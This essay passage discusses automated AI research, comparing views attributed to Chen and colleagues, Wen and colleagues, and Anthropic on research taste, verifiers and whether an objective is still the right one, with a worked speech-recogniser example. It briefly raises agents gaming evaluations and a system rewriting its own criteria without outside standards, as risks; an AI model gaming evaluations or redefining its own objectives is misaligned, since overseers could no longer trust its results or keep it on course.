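An experiment either can or can't answer its question, even when experts find it hard to tell which, but whether the question is worth answering also depends on what people want. Chen and colleagues make the same distinction. They observe that their classification of self-improvement methods, by what a system improves and who checks the result, takes the objective as given, so it doesn't cover whether the objective is still the right one.

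Suppose a company asks agents to improve a speech recogniser and measures progress by its error rate on studio recordings. When studio recordings make up 90% of customers' audio, cutting that error rate from 8% to 4% spares customers 3.6 mistakes in every 100 words. Over the next year, most customers switch to transcribing phone calls, and studio audio falls to 10%. The agents halve the studio error rate again, to 2%, but this spares customers only 0.2 mistakes in every 100 words. If the recogniser gets 20% of words wrong on phone calls, halving that rate instead would have spared them 9.

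The error rates are accurate and the recogniser has improved, so this is not reward hacking, and a stricter verifier would confirm the same result. The agents could discover the change if they had data on what customers transcribe and instructions to act on it, but the criterion would then be "fewest mistakes for customers", and someone would have to judge whether that is the right one. A hospital, for instance, might care far more about one mistake in the name of a drug than about ten mistakes in small talk.

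Anthropic argues that models may acquire research taste, the sense of which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach, just as they learned to explain why a joke is funny. It cites the rise from 51% to 64% as an early sign. It also argues that taste may matter less than people think, because major new ideas in AI arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and agents are already good at that.

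Wen and colleagues suggest that if good research taste only means picking directions that turn out well, agents that can easily try hundreds of directions may not need it. Their agents succeeded in several directions that the researchers had expected to fail. This approach requires a reliable way to identify the successes, and the agents had the server's score for this. Wen and colleagues therefore expect the main difficulty in alignment research to shift from having ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't game.

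Anthropic concedes that the judgement of a great researcher might not come from more data and computing power, in which case progress would have to wait for a new idea about how to build AI systems. Chen and colleagues argue that better verifiers can make it easier to check whether a direction is working, but not to choose what deserves checking. This would hold even if AI systems did gain a great researcher's judgement. A system that also rewrote its own criteria would have no fixed outside standard, and Chen and colleagues see nothing in principle to keep it on course.

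These positions conflict less than they seem to, because taste includes both prediction and preference. A model could learn the predictive part, such as whether a line of research will produce a faster training method, from the outcomes of earlier projects, much as forecasting models learn from news. Wen and colleagues note that agents record every failed attempt, whereas people usually publish only what worked, so the training data should improve. Feedback would still be slow for research that takes years to show results, and there would be none for projects nobody tried.

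A record of outcomes is not enough to decide what the research should be for, because that is a matter of preference. By Anthropic's own conservative count, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety work. The share was about 12% for research that AI carried out itself. Agents could estimate how much each additional percentage point would improve safety and slow progress on capabilities. But whether 6% is enough depends on how much risk people will accept for faster progress, and people inside and outside the company disagree about that.
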